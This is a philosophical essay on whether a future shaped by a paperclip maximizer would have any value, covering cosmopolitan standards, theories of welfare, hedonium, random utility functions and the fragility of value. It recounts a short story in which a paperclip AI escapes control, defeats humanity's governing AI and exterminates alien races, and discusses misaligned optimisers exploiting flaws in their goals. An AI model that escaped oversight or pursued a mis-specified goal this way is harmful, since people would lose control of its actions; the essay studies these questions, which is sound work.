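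But we need a test for which differences are "legitimate". Appiah grants that the two ideals will sometimes clash, and calls cosmopolitanism "the name not of the solution but of the challenge", in a sentence quoted in The American Interest (2007). The Los Angeles Times' *Thinking globally, acting locally* quotes his view that different societies should embody different values, so long as these are "values worth living by". A Carnegie Council reviewer objects that we still lack a principle for telling which differences to accept, and a standard for rating galaxies lacks one too.

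*In the Name of All That Needs Saving* suggests letting groups live apart. If two flatmates want red walls and the third wants blue, they should paint a third of the flat blue rather than all of it purple. In a universe divided this way, small minorities would keep their own regions and anyone could leave, though this would help the fighters only if they were able to go.

A more diverse future can also have lower welfare. Suppose one galaxy has a thousand ways of life and fairly happy inhabitants, while in another everyone lives the same way and is somewhat happier. Appiah told Yates that he does not value diversity for its own sake. He could accept a single way of life if everyone came to see it as the best, though he doubts that there is one best way. Yudkowsky values novelty and diversity more, and his 2011 paper treats indifference to them as a cause of sterile futures. However, *Complexity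 of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* argues that agents with the full complexity of human values might still create a simple future. If so, a judge who insisted on variety would mark down a future that thoughtful people had chosen.

Defenders can reply that better reflection would fill these gaps. In an exchange in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, one participant asks what an ideal cosmopolitan value system would imply about diverging values, and describes extrapolated volition as an informal account of how humanity could work out such answers. We can already judge a galaxy of nothing but paperclips without settling how to treat cruelty or variety, because it has no inhabitants and no ways of life. If the galaxy also contains the maximizer, we have to know whether the maximizer qualifies for concern.

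### Whether the standard is circular

It would be easy to rig this standard. Suppose someone studies the paperclip galaxy for a century and is delighted by it. We might reply that she cannot really have understood it, or that she is indiscriminate rather than generous. If we would say this about anyone who approved of the paperclips, then we have ruled out in advance any cosmopolitan judge who approves of them, and the judges' unanimous disapproval is no evidence against the paperclips.

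To avoid this, we have to describe the judge without mentioning paperclips. She might know all the facts and never value something less because it is unfamiliar or lacks a human body. That makes her impartial, but a paperclip maximizer is also impartial in a way, since it counts every clip equally, whoever made it and wherever it is. The human cosmopolitan is impartial about lives and experiences, whoever has them. Her concern for these is an ethical commitment, and we cannot justify it just by pointing out how broad it is.

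Yudkowsky accepts much of this in *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. He grants that talk of an AI that shares "our values" sounds like a demand that future civilisations consist of "squishy meat creatures with ten fingers". Researchers who dislike the phrase want future sentient beings to develop without undue constraint. He replies that this wish is itself one of their preferences, and that other powerful processes need not satisfy it. Natural selection, for example, does nothing to spare gazelles an agonising death. He writes that even the idea that we should not impose narrow limits on future minds is "written down nowhere in the universe except a handful of human brains".

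He thinks this strengthens his case. His opponents want a free and varied future, and hope to get one by leaving artificial minds alone. That would work if every capable mind came to care about freedom and variety, but on his view most possible minds would not. He calls a version of this claim the "fragility of cosmopolitan value". An agent that did not care would have no reason of its own to leave room for anyone else, so people who want a cosmopolitan future have to make sure the agent cares. The argument starts from what his opponents already want and does not depend on their cosmopolitanism being objectively correct. It fails against anyone who thinks that a sufficiently powerful mind would be moved by moral truth, and it does not address those who object to the control itself, whatever the outcome.

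A critic can also turn the concession against him. If only some humans hold cosmopolitan values, then calling paperclips worthless "even from a cosmopolitan standpoint" means that they are worthless even to the most broad-minded members of one species. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a commenter replies to a remark that most people in the discussion would like to get rid of our habit of setting insiders against outsiders. The commenter asks whether the speaker merely has less of this habit than average and wishes everyone were "as cosmopolitan". The sociologist Calhoun makes a similar charge about politics in *Cosmopolitan Liberalism and its Limits*. He thinks that some of what passes for openness to the world depends on personal privilege, and he calls it the "class consciousness of frequent travelers".

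A related complaint is that many past cosmopolitans were racists or misogynists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that their own ideal of world citizenship shows what was wrong with those views, so they were not cosmopolitan enough. If a judge underrated the beings in the gas clouds, we could likewise correct her by appealing to principles she already holds. We could not correct a paperclip maximizer this way, because it holds no such principles.

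A critic who calls the cosmopolitan standard parochial could mean either of two things. She could mean that it favours the people who hold it, as a rule that only creatures with ten fingers matter would favour us. Yudkowsky denies this, and he is right so far as the standard ranks a galaxy of strange, flourishing minds as highly as our own. She could also mean that few minds hold it. Yudkowsky concedes this, but it does not make him a chauvinist, since a rule that few people accept may still treat everyone fairly. This reply will not satisfy a critic who accepts only a standard that would motivate every possible mind, including the paperclip maximizer. But she has to explain why the maximizer's indifference should count against the standard when a torturer's indifference to his victims does not count against our judgment that torture is bad.

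## Whether anything in a paperclip future would have value

The second premise of the exclusion argument is that a paperclip future has zero or near-zero value under every credible theory of value. But such a future may contain two very different kinds of thing, the clips and whatever made them and now guards them. People who call the future worthless are usually thinking of the clips, while those who hope to find something good in it usually look to the maker.

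### Paperclips on the main theories of welfare

Hedonists think that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) traces the view back to Epicurus and names Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick among its defenders. Paperclips feel neither pleasure nor pain, so to a hedonist a galaxy of them is worth nothing. A few philosophers suspect that all matter has some faint experience. But they have no reason to think that iron has better experiences as a paperclip than as ore, so even on their view the maximizer would not have improved the galaxy.

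On desire theories, a life goes well when the one who lives it gets what they want. Paperclips have no desires, but the maximizer wants them to exist. If satisfying that desire is good, the good belongs to the maximizer's life, so paperclips that nobody wanted would have no value of this kind.

Other philosophers list things that are good whether or not anyone wants them. One of the most comprehensive lists is William Frankena's, from 1973, to which Yudkowsky gave its own page under "Value" in 2016. Nearly all of its eighteen groups of goods need somebody to have them, including health, happiness, knowledge, virtue, friendship and freedom. A paperclip galaxy would have truth and peace only in the sense that an empty universe does, in that there are truths about it and nobody there is at war. Frankena's entry on beauty covers only beauty "in objects contemplated", which requires someone to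 contemplate them.

According to the encyclopedia, the list omits wildernesses and animal species, which many people now think are valuable in themselves, perhaps even if no one ever sees them. If unseen things can have value, paperclips might have it too.

### Things that nobody will ever see

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, thought this was a mistake. He granted that we call scenery beautiful, but said nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". He concluded that beauty and knowledge are worth seeking only so far as they contribute to happiness or to the excellence of human existence. He set aside our effects on non-human intelligences because nobody could yet study them scientifically, so the word "human" here need not be chauvinistic. His more basic claim was that nothing is good out of relation to "some consciousness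 or feeling", and an alien's consciousness would presumably count.

Moore (1903), in the *Hedonism* chapter of *Principia Ethica*, replied that he did consider it rational. He asks us to imagine a world with everything we most admire on earth, such as mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, in such proportions that nothing jars. Then we imagine the ugliest world we can, "simply one heap of filth". No human being could ever live in or see either world. Moore thinks it would still be better for the beautiful one to exist. He adds that if we could achieve nothing greater, it would be our duty to make the world more beautiful. If he is right that the beautiful world is better, some things are good even though nobody experiences them.

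That last step doesn't quite follow. The beautiful world might be better only because filth is bad in itself, and so could still be worth nothing. Comparing the beautiful world with no world at all would have been a more direct test, but our intuitions about that comparison are much weaker.

But if Moore is right, paperclips have some value as long as they are beautiful. A paperclip is neatly designed, and nothing in a galaxy of them would clash, but the world Moore describes is beautiful because it contains many different things in proportion to one another. The maximizer would also have taken apart the mountains and stars for raw material. A paperclip galaxy is therefore probably worse, by Moore's test, than the lifeless galaxy it replaced. Some participants in *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* objected to the maximizer for this reason, though another asked whether "majestic paperclip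 engineering" could not also be cool.

In *The Ideal*, a later chapter of the same book, Moore himself calls the value of unseen beauty "so small as to be negligible" compared with the value of being conscious of beauty. He eventually stopped attributing even that much value to it. According to *The Last Man* (Lamb, 2018), by 1912 Moore thought that anything good in itself seemed to require both feeling and some other form of consciousness, and in 1942 he wrote that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having some experience.

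One participant in the LessWrong discussion reached a view close to Moore's from 1903. The participant considered two lifeless planets that look like identical dull rocks, but one has replicas of every museum and library on Earth buried at its centre, where nobody will ever find them. All else being equal, the participant would pick the planet with the museums, but would not pay five dollars for it.

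The philosopher Richard Routley (later Sylvan) described a similar case in 1973. The last person to survive the collapse of the world system destroys every animal and plant he can, perhaps painlessly. Routley used the case to attack a principle he considered central to Western ethics, that people may do as they wish so long as they do not harm others or irreparably harm themselves. The last man does not violate this principle, but Routley thought he plainly acts wrongly. In a second version, there are many last people, and they exterminate the wild animals and turn the forests into quarries and plantations for the best of reasons, perhaps just to meet reasonable needs. Routley thought they also behave badly.

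Lamb points out that Routley did not conclude in 1973 that living things have value in themselves, although later philosophers often used the last man case to argue that they do. That conclusion requires a further step, because an act can be wrong without making the world worse. The last man's destructiveness might be a vice regardless of what he destroys. Don Mannison, an early critic, thought the case rests only on a feeling some people have about it, and held that a world without valuers contains no values.

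Routley's case gives no reason to value paperclips, even to someone who shares his feeling about it. Suppose the last woman alive spends her final afternoon straightening every paperclip in an abandoned office. Hardly anyone would think she does something wrong, or that the office is worse afterwards. The maximizer is much more like Routley's last people, since it turns forests into wire for what it considers an excellent reason. An environmental ethic that condemns the last people gives us a reason to rate the paperclip galaxy below an untouched one.

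A participant in the LessWrong discussion wanted to keep the maximizer for a sentimental reason, which was that paperclips are a human invention and would be "a sort of memorial to humanity". If a memorial has value when nobody will visit it, a few clips would probably be enough, and a trillion more would add very little.

### Hedonium as the hard case

People often say that the paperclip galaxy is bad because it is one simple pattern repeated endlessly. Hedonium is a good test of that explanation. The EA Forum defines it as the universe's resources arranged to produce as much pleasurable experience as possible, and credits the term to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman. In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), quoted on the web page *Hedonium*, Bostrom imagines how an AI with hedonism as its final goal might make it. The AI turns matter into efficient computers and runs euphoric digital minds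 on them. To save resources, it leaves out every mental faculty that pleasure does not require, so the result might be little more than reward circuitry copied across the galaxy.

A galaxy of hedonium and a galaxy of paperclips might be hard to tell apart from outside, since both are monotonous and contain nothing we would recognise as a society. Yet a classical hedonist may rate the hedonium as the best of all possible futures and the paperclips at zero. Some people accept this result. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* suggests that classical utilitarianism may eventually imply that we should convert the world into hedonium, though for the foreseeable future even strict utilitarians should aim at something less uniform. LessWrong's entry on hedonium notes that others take the unattractiveness of the idea as evidence that happiness is not the only thing worth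 having.

In 1912 Moore argued that a hedonist must prefer a world of pleasure alone, with no knowledge, love, enjoyment of beauty or moral qualities, to a world that has all of these and very slightly less pleasure. He found this absurd, so he and the hedonist would disagree sharply about hedonium. But both would put the value of a heap of paperclips that no one experiences or admires at or very near zero.

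So simplicity and repetition are poor signs of worthlessness. If each of N identical objects has value v, and their arrangement adds a further value c, the whole is worth

N × v + c

The term c comes from Moore, who held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. A classical hedonist sets c at zero, so doubling the amount of hedonium doubles its value. Someone who thinks an exact copy of an experience adds nothing would value a whole galaxy of hedonium about as much as one speck. Someone who counts novelty as a good, as Frankena did, would also value the galaxy less than the hedonist does, though perhaps still above zero. Paperclips have a v of zero on all these views, so more of them add nothing to the sum. A galaxy of worthless clips could still have value if c were positive, but anyone who claims that it does has to explain what the arrangement adds, and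 beauty is the only candidate so far.

In Bostrom's hedonium scenario, the AI takes any shortcut that preserves pleasure as the AI defines it. If that definition is wrong, the circuits may feel nothing, and then even a hedonist would have to rate the galaxy at zero. The hedonium would be a proxy object, like the tiny smiling faces. Nobody could tell this from how simple or repetitive the circuits were.

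### What the maker might add

Any value in a paperclip future would lie in the work of making the paperclips rather than in the paperclips. Arun points out that filling a galaxy with them would require better ways to extract and process raw materials, interplanetary missions, enormous supplies of energy and enough intelligence to coordinate it all. This would involve science and engineering on a vast scale, and he speculates that sustained creative thought might call for play and art as well.

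Arun thinks that this could happen even under a central controller that still enforces the goal. The parts of the civilisation would then cooperate like the cells of a body, but some would go rogue, as cells become cancerous. The controller would tolerate a few of them when culling them used more resources than it saved. An ecosystem of rogue machines might grow up inside the civilisation.

The LessWrong discussion began with a choice between two futures, one in which all life and intelligence dies except for a paperclip maximizer, and one in which the maximizer dies too. Participants variously called the maximizer better than nothing, worse than nothing and about the same. Some of their reasons had little to do with the maximizer's own worth, such as the chance that life would evolve again if nothing prevented it. One participant therefore preferred to compare the maximizer with a universe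 that would stay sterile forever, and argued that it could do fairly well on several theories of welfare. How well it could do depends heavily on whether it has experiences.

| Theory | A maker that feels nothing | A maker with experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Zero | Good or bad, depending on its pleasures and pains |
| Desire satisfaction | Good, if unfelt desires count and it gets most of what it wants | Good, if it gets most of what it wants |
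| Frankena's list | Perhaps activity, power and some kinds of knowledge | Also consciousness, satisfaction and experiences of achievement |
| Moore in 1903 | Slightly bad, if it destroys natural beauty | Good if it admires something beautiful, and bad if it suffers |

The entries for desire satisfaction are less certain than they seem, because a maximizer always wants more. One participant observed that after converting every galaxy within reach, it might still want to convert the parts of reality it can never reach, and that if frustrated desires count against a life, its life could have negative value overall. Another compared it to a cow that wants to be eaten, saying that wanting such a life makes it less bad, but not good.

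Objective lists give more support, especially for people who admire achievement. One participant chose the maximizer because it would have to solve hard problems in physics and logistics, and would achieve "many triumphs I would like a descendant of humanity to achieve". This would not have persuaded Moore. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he saw no value in achievement for its own sake, and in 1903 gave knowledge little or none. He most valued personal affection and the admiring enjoyment of beauty. A maximizer might enjoy looking at its paperclips, but on Moore's view the paperclips would also have to deserve that enjoyment.

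*The Last Paperclip*, a short story on LessWrong, tries to make the best case for a paperclip maximizer. Its author does not want anyone to build one, and wrote the story to defend the claim that a superintelligent AI's future will at least be interesting. A lonely man on a comet asks a general-purpose AI for paperclips and forgets to give it human values. The AI escapes, fights a long war with the benevolent AI that governs humanity, and spreads through the universe as a swarm of probes. The probes include explorers, fighters, makers, and herders who stop the clouds of clips from collapsing into stars. They tell one another stories, because stories carry useful information, and fight near-religious wars over the best probe design. When a black hole explodes and releases energy for more clips, one probe feels a brief, inexplicable rush of joy. At the end, that probe and an old friend compare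 how many clips they have made, and the friend, who has made fewer, agrees to become paperclips.

The ending is touching, but the friendship and joy are there because a human wrote them in. The story shows that we can imagine a maximizer's future with something good in it, but does little to show that such a future is likely. By the end, the swarm has also exterminated a trillion alien races, a loss that would far outweigh a few friendships between probes. One commenter added that a future can make an interesting story without being interesting to anyone inside it. A war, for example, can fascinate historians even if everyone who fought in it was bored or terrified.

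### Why the maker might add little, or make things worse

The maximizer does science only because science leads to more clips. Once it has the best designs for its clips and factories, it has no more use for research, and an agent without our dislike of boredom would not miss it. In the story, the probes never agree on the best design, so they argue for a very long time. But they eventually stop exploring and begin a far longer wait beside the black hole, where a probe gathers enough energy for a single clip every few eons. If the exploration lasts ten billion years and the wait a hundred trillion, exploration takes up only about a ten-thousandth of the total time. Whatever was good in it still counts, so its end makes the total value smaller than the size of the galaxy might suggest, but does not reduce it to zero.

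Arun hopes that evolution might keep things lively for longer, but commenters on *The Last Paperclip* doubted it. Evolution produces novelty only when copying, inherited variation and selection all fall within a fairly narrow range, and researchers who simulate it on computers often see novelty vanish as the system settles into a dull equilibrium. There may also be too little time. If a one-kilogram machine and its descendants doubled in number every generation, they would outweigh the Milky Way after about 140 generations. Another objection in the LessWrong discussion was that machines can check their data for copying errors so thoroughly that almost no mutations survive.

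This reply works well against random mutation, but less well against changes that arise when a maximizer designs new minds. The maximizer can verify that a distant subordinate has an exact copy of its goal, but an exact copy does not guarantee that a newly designed mind will interpret the goal as intended. The maximizer has strong reason to prevent such mistakes, but we cannot say how often it would fail.

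A more serious doubt is whether anyone in that future would be conscious. The maximizer has no reason to give itself or its workers experiences unless these help it to make paperclips. If unfeeling machinery can do the same work with fewer resources, the maximizer will build that instead. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a society full of technological marvels with nobody in it who is conscious or could benefit from them, and calls it a Disneyland without children. The paperclip civilisation, with its laboratories and star-faring probes, could be like that. According to hedonism, it would then have no value. Much of what Frankena lists as valuable would also be missing, and it is at best controversial whether unfelt calculation counts as knowledge, or turning a galaxy into paperclips without feeling anything counts as an achievement.

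We don't know enough about consciousness to say how likely this is. Pleasure and pain seem to help steer human behavior, which is some evidence that a capable agent would have something similar. A defender of the maker might define happiness as an internal signal that things are going well, which would make almost any agent happy some of the time. But that definition would also make a thermostat happy when the room reached the right temperature, and few people would consider that kind of happiness valuable.

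If the maximizer's minds do have experiences, those experiences may be bad. Pain is an effective way to keep a creature at its task, and a maximizer would use it wherever it worked better than the alternatives. Participants in the LessWrong discussion also worried that a maximizer might have reasons to simulate its ancestors, including their misery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Moore thought pain was a much greater evil than pleasure is a good. If an hour of pain takes away twice as much value as an hour of equally intense pleasure adds, then workers who spent more than a third of their conscious hours in pain and the rest in pleasure would make the future worse than an empty one. Sidgwick weighed the two equally, so he would have set the threshold at half.

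### No value, or a negligible share of it

A galaxy of paperclips and their maker might have no value, or it might have a tiny fraction of the value the same matter could have produced. People often confuse these two claims.

Suppose a paperclip maximizer controls a galaxy with a hundred billion suns' worth of usable matter and, to make as many paperclips as possible, keeps only one part in a billion for minds. Suppose also, generously, that each kilogram of these minds does as much good as a kilogram of matter in the best future. If value grows in proportion to the resources that produce it, the galaxy achieves a billionth of the value it could have, far below the threshold of a thousandth. But a billionth of the usable matter is still a hundred suns' worth, more than 10²² times the mass of all the human brains now alive. If the minds made from it had good experiences, their lives could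 easily contain more value than the whole of human history.

On these assumptions, the galaxy has some value, but only a negligible share of what it could have had, unless value has a low ceiling. Someone can still say that paperclips are worthless if they mean only the paperclips themselves. To call the whole future worthless, they must also claim either that the paperclip maker feels nothing and thought without feeling is worthless, or that the value the maker adds is too small to count.

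How much it matters whether the maximizer feels happiness or misery depends on the alternative. Even the smallest trace of either could decide the matter if the universe would otherwise be sterile forever, but a trace of happiness will rarely change the answer if the alternative is a galaxy of flourishing strangers.

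## From paperclips to most possible goals

The verdict on paperclip galaxies matters far more if it also applies to other goals. According to Yudkowsky and Arbital, almost any goal that nobody chose with value in mind would lead to a future no better than paperclips if an agent pursued it to the limit.

This is because everything an agent makes uses matter and energy. An agent that wants giant clocks has nothing against music, but it could use the matter in the musicians to make more clocks. The same goes for an agent that wants gold cubes, or the digits of pi carved on as many granite slabs as possible. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky sums this up as "no free lunch", meaning that good things exist because somebody who values them works to produce them.

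This seems right about clocks and cubes, but a few examples can't show that it is right about most goals. There are infinitely many possible goals, so "most" has no meaning until we say how to count them.

### Drawing a goal at random

Arbital's *Random utility function* deals with the counting by imagining that we draw a goal at random. We write each utility function as a computer program that takes a description of an outcome and returns a number. Let K(U) be the length in bits of the shortest program for a utility function U, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity. The probability of drawing U is then proportional to

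2^(−K(U))

Every extra bit halves the probability, as if we wrote the program by tossing a coin for each bit. A goal that takes 1,000 bits to specify is therefore 2⁹⁹⁰ (about 10²⁹⁸) times less likely than one that takes 10 bits.

The attainable optimum of a utility function is the highest-scoring future that an agent could bring about. Arbital's complexity of value thesis is that the attainable optimum of a random utility function will, with very high probability, have almost no value.

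The plain rule needs some repairs, as Arbital notes. Some programs run forever without returning a number. The rule also gives a large share of the probability to extremely short programs, and one of these might give every outcome the same score. An agent with that goal would have no reason to do anything, so it would neither ruin nor improve the galaxy. We might also want to leave out goals that no agent could feasibly pursue. A random utility function here therefore doesn't mean one that gives every outcome its own unrelated random number, since nothing an agent learned about one outcome would help it guess the score of another. The term also doesn't refer to the goal of a randomly chosen real agent, which would have been shaped by the agent's history.

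Another difficulty is that some goals are easy to satisfy completely. If an agent wants there to be at least one paperclip, a flourishing galaxy with a single paperclip in it scores as high as a galaxy made entirely of paperclips. No single attainable future is then best by the agent's goal, and how good the future is depends on what the agent does with everything it doesn't care about. Arbital's thesis is clearest for goals where more of something is always better.

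### What the huge number leaves out

The thesis concerns the chance of drawing any goal with a good optimum, so it doesn't follow directly from the figure of 10²⁹⁸. If a full description of what is valuable takes 1,000 bits, a random draw will practically never produce that description, but many other goals may also have good optima. Similarly, any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about one in 10⁶⁸, but half of all possible orders have a red card on top.

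Let G be the set of goals whose attainable optimum is good, and let P(U) be the probability of drawing U. The chance of drawing a goal in G is

P(G) = the sum of P(U) over every U in G

If one in a hundred goals of each length belonged to G, P(G) would be about one in a hundred, no matter how unlikely each individual goal was.

Small variations on a single good goal wouldn't raise the sum by much. Adding ten bits of harmless detail, such as a slight preference for blue, to a 1,000-bit goal gives 1,024 variants. Each variant is 1,024 times less likely than the original, so together they are only as likely as the original. Adding longer details can't raise the total without limit either, because a program needs bits to mark where it ends. P(G) could be large only if there were good goals that don't share the same long core. Agents with those goals would want something quite different from what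 we want and still make good futures. We can't infer whether such agents are common from the length of one good goal.

The number also depends on the programming language. Switching between general-purpose languages changes K(U) by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between the two. But a translator could easily be thousands of bits long, enough to cancel a gap of 990. In a language with a single short command for "flourishing civilisation", the good goal might take 10 bits and paperclips 1,000. A defender of the thesis will fairly object that whoever designed this language hid the information in it. If so, good goals are improbable only relative to languages that nobody designed around what we care about.

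A short description may also be enough if the agent can consult the world. A long symphony has no short description of its own, but "the tune that man is whistling" may identify it for somebody in the room. Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* limits its claim to an AI that has to be complete as it stands and cannot take in a large amount of further data from human advice. It denies only that there is a "simple and non-meta" solution, which leaves open a short goal that directs the agent to find out what people care about.

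### If value is one simple thing

All this assumes that value takes a long description, which some people dispute. A classical hedonist would describe it using only pleasure and pain. Schmidhuber proposed the progress an agent makes in compressing its sensory data. Data are compressible when they contain a pattern, so an agent makes progress by finding patterns it had missed. According to Arbital, Schmidhuber expected this goal to lead to science and art.

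Arbital reports that Yudkowsky replied that an agent could make much more compression progress by building boxes that encrypt long, regular strings of ones and zeros. The output looks like noise until the box reveals the key, and then the agent can compress all of it at once. A galaxy full of such boxes would produce a lot of compression but no science. Schmidhuber could answer that the boxes are good if compression progress is what matters, but he had recommended the goal because he thought it would lead to science and art.

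Arbital's *Complexity of value* gives the same reply to anyone who tries to reduce all the goods on Frankena's list to happiness. Freedom often makes people happier, but a powerful agent that wanted only happiness would look for whatever produces the most of it, and a large number of brains set to maximum happiness would produce more of it than a free society. If we still prefer the free society, we don't value freedom only as a means to happiness, though this won't persuade a hedonist who prefers the brains.

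Suppose the hedonist is right and the correct goal takes only 40 bits to describe. It is then 2⁹⁶⁰ times more likely to be drawn than a given goal of 1,000 bits, so it can't be dismissed for having a long description. Its chance of being drawn is still only about one in a trillion. Arbital's thesis could therefore hold even if value were simple, provided that few other goals yielded much pleasure. It could also fail when value is very complicated, if many different goals led to futures with a good part of that value. Whether value has a short description is a separate question from whether most goals lead to worthless futures, although "complexity of value" is now used as the name for a thesis about each question.

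We can't settle either question by how a future looks, because complex values may lead to a simple outcome. In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, the computer engineer Wei Dai imagines an alien with all the values of a typical human, plus an overriding desire to fill the universe with bliss. While that is out of reach, he behaves like anybody else. If he hands his values to a superintelligent AI, the universe becomes very simple, though his values are at least as complex as ours. Wei Dai suspects that we may be similar. Most of our desires are easy to satisfy, so if someone wants a comfortable house, good friends and as much music as possible, and receives a galaxy, nearly all of it will go to music. A simple criterion can also lead to a complex outcome, as when natural selection produced coral reefs and peacocks.

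### A mind that lacks only boredom

A value can be very complex without being fragile. A novel of a million characters can survive many misprints, but a twelve-character password is useless if one character is wrong. People who think value is fragile think it is like the password, in that an agent strongly optimising a goal that omits one component can destroy most of the future's worth.

The best-known example in *Value is Fragile* is a mind that shares nearly all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one superb experience and replays it forever, everywhere it can reach.

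Omitting something as small as a taste for variety does a lot of damage. Suppose that ten kinds of experience score 100, 99.9, 99.8 and so on, down to 99.1, for each unit of resources. Dividing the resources equally among them gives an average of 99.55. A mind with even a mild taste for variety will accept this loss of less than half a per cent, but a mind without one will put everything into the top experience, even though it agrees with us about how good each experience is on its own.

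Yudkowsky also describes a mind that cares about the feelings of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not about whether any of it really happens, so it spends eternity feeling that it has done things it hasn't. Another mind makes real discoveries that nobody enjoys, because its goal leaves out subjective experience. He admits that he isn't sure whether this second mind is possible. He claims that there is more than one value whose omission alone would be fatal, but not that this is true of every value. In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of the list of things whose loss would destroy most of the expected value of the future.

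A classical hedonist will not object to the boredom case, since endless replay of a superb experience is close to hedonium. Even people who think exact copies add nothing can rank this future above the paperclips, because it contains one superb experience.

It is also hard to say exactly what the mind is missing. *In Praise of Boredom* points out that we wouldn't want to get bored with breathing, even though we repeat the same movements for decades. A mind with a simple rule against repetition might fill its galaxy with successive digits of pi. The digits would satisfy the rule because they never settle into a repeating pattern, but almost nobody would like the result.

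### How much a cosmopolitan insists on

The "fragility of cosmopolitan value", as Yudkowsky calls it, depends on how much a cosmopolitan asks of a future. People who believe they would welcome any alien future usually take for granted that it will contain sentient beings who enjoy their experiences, and that those experiences will vary. They also expect the beings to be in touch with something beyond their own pleasant feelings, and to learn, discover and choose freely. A randomly drawn goal would be unlikely to include these conditions, which *Value is Fragile* argues these people overlook because they seem too obvious to mention.

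But the conditions are few and fairly general, while according to the essay's main claim, a valuable future requires "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morality and from the standards by which we revise it. A species that evolved on another planet could satisfy every condition without inheriting anything from us. Yudkowsky comes close to granting this in *In Praise of Boredom*, where he writes that we might even want to be friends with aliens who had independently evolved just the few most important values. A judge who required only conscious beings who enjoy their lives would accept many more futures than he does. Value is less fragile by a more generous standard, so the cosmopolitan outlook that protects the verdict on paperclips from the charge of chauvinism also makes it harder to extend that verdict to most goals.

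### Whether any capable agent would need boredom

Critics also object to the boredom case on the grounds that any capable agent might need something like boredom, because an agent that settles too early on one way of doing things will miss better ways. *Against Against Boredom* compares boredom with simulated annealing, a search method in which a computer deliberately makes some wrong moves to escape from a solution that is better only than its neighbours. Suffering from monotony would push a mind out of such traps in the same way.

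Yudkowsky had anticipated this. Someone who moves to a town with ten restaurants and cares only about eating the best food as often as possible will try all ten, perhaps several times, and then go to the best one every night for the rest of her life. Humans would tire of the same restaurant, because we want some novelty for its own sake. *Value is Fragile* argues that the vast majority of possible maximizers would behave like this diner. Simulated annealing also works this way, since the computer normally makes fewer and fewer wrong moves as the search goes on.

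The critics' argument is stronger if the environment keeps changing. An agent with rivals may never be able to stop exploring, because the rivals keep finding new ways to beat it and its best methods may stop working. That would preserve a kind of variety while the competition lasted, but an agent that had already won would no longer have this reason to explore. Competition also wouldn't guarantee that anyone enjoyed the variety, because exploration is useful to an agent whether or not it has experiences.

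### How small a mistake would be fatal

The AI researcher Katja Grace questions the fragility thesis in *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019). She observes that the usual examples describe someone who writes down a list of values and leaves out an entire item, such as consciousness, which is like describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many faces also gets them slightly wrong, but its output usually looks very much like a face. A system that had learned about human flourishing from many examples might likewise get it only slightly wrong. Grace thinks even a written description could be close if a hundred people worked on it for a hundred years.

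One commenter objected that a maximizer would find the "bugs" in any such model and exploit them. A system can produce typical faces very reliably, but an agent searching for the image with the highest possible face score may end up with a pattern no human would recognise as a face. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, gives the general argument in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), calling it "extremal Goodhart". Two standards may agree well on ordinary cases but can diverge across the far larger range that an extreme search covers. The option that scores highest by the slightly wrong standard is then no better, by the right standard, than a random arrangement of matter. Yudkowsky has also claimed that if we began to alter an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI made from it would fall rapidly.

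Whether the agreement breaks down depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose an agent's score for each option is its true value plus an error, and that value and error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. On average, half of any high score is true value, so searching harder keeps improving the result. Now suppose that most errors are tiny, but one option in a million has an enormous error, and these enormous errors vary widely in size. A search through a billion options will find about a thousand of them, and the highest-scoring option will almost certainly be the one with the largest error. Its true value will be about average, and the average arrangement of matter is worthless. Carlsmith cautions that extremal Goodhart isn't an airtight argument, and that someone would have to say much more about when and why the correlation fails.

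Grace also doubts that a mistaken goal would be the only one shaping the universe. Corporations and political processes already pursue things that most people don't want, and laws and social pressure keep correcting them. If we could keep correcting an AI with slightly wrong values, the outcome would depend on whether our corrections kept up with its growing influence. This argument concerns how such a future might come about. It doesn't address how good the future would be if an agent fully optimised the wrong goal. On that question, she suggests that we might recognise the result as a wondrous utopia, though not the best one.

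### How narrow the target is

Even a wonderful future might fall far short of the best feasible one. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask how many of the futures we could plausibly reach come close to it. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible future, and near-best if it has at least 90 per cent. A theory of value is "fussy" if, by its standard, mostly-great futures are very unlikely (below 1 per cent, say) unless people try harder than they do now to bring about the best outcomes. Otherwise it is "easygoing". *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, compares a near-best future to an uninhabited island. A ship with a good navigator can reach even a tiny island, so a fussy theory does not imply that we will fail to reach such a future.

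Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that nearly all plausible theories are fussy. How value increases with resources determines why.

| Type of theory | The target | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded, with value proportional to resources | Very narrow | Most reachable resources must go to something close to the single best use |
| Unbounded, with value rising faster than resources | Narrower still | Even small losses of resources cost a great deal |
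| Unbounded, with diminishing returns | Narrow | More resources always add something, so no modest future comes close to the best |
| A ceiling on the value of the whole universe | Very narrow in practice | Our share of the universe is too small for the ceiling to matter |
| A low ceiling on the difference we make, counting goods and bads separately | Narrow | A trace of bad can cancel half the possible value |
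| A low ceiling on the difference we make, subtracting bads from goods first | Broad | A large surplus of good makes up for many flaws |

On proportional theories, a future's value depends on how well it uses its matter as well as on its size. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses of matter to produce far more value per kilogram than almost all others, much as a few books sell far more copies than the rest. In one survey they cite, over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If human experiences already vary that much, those of minds designed for intense experience could vary far more.

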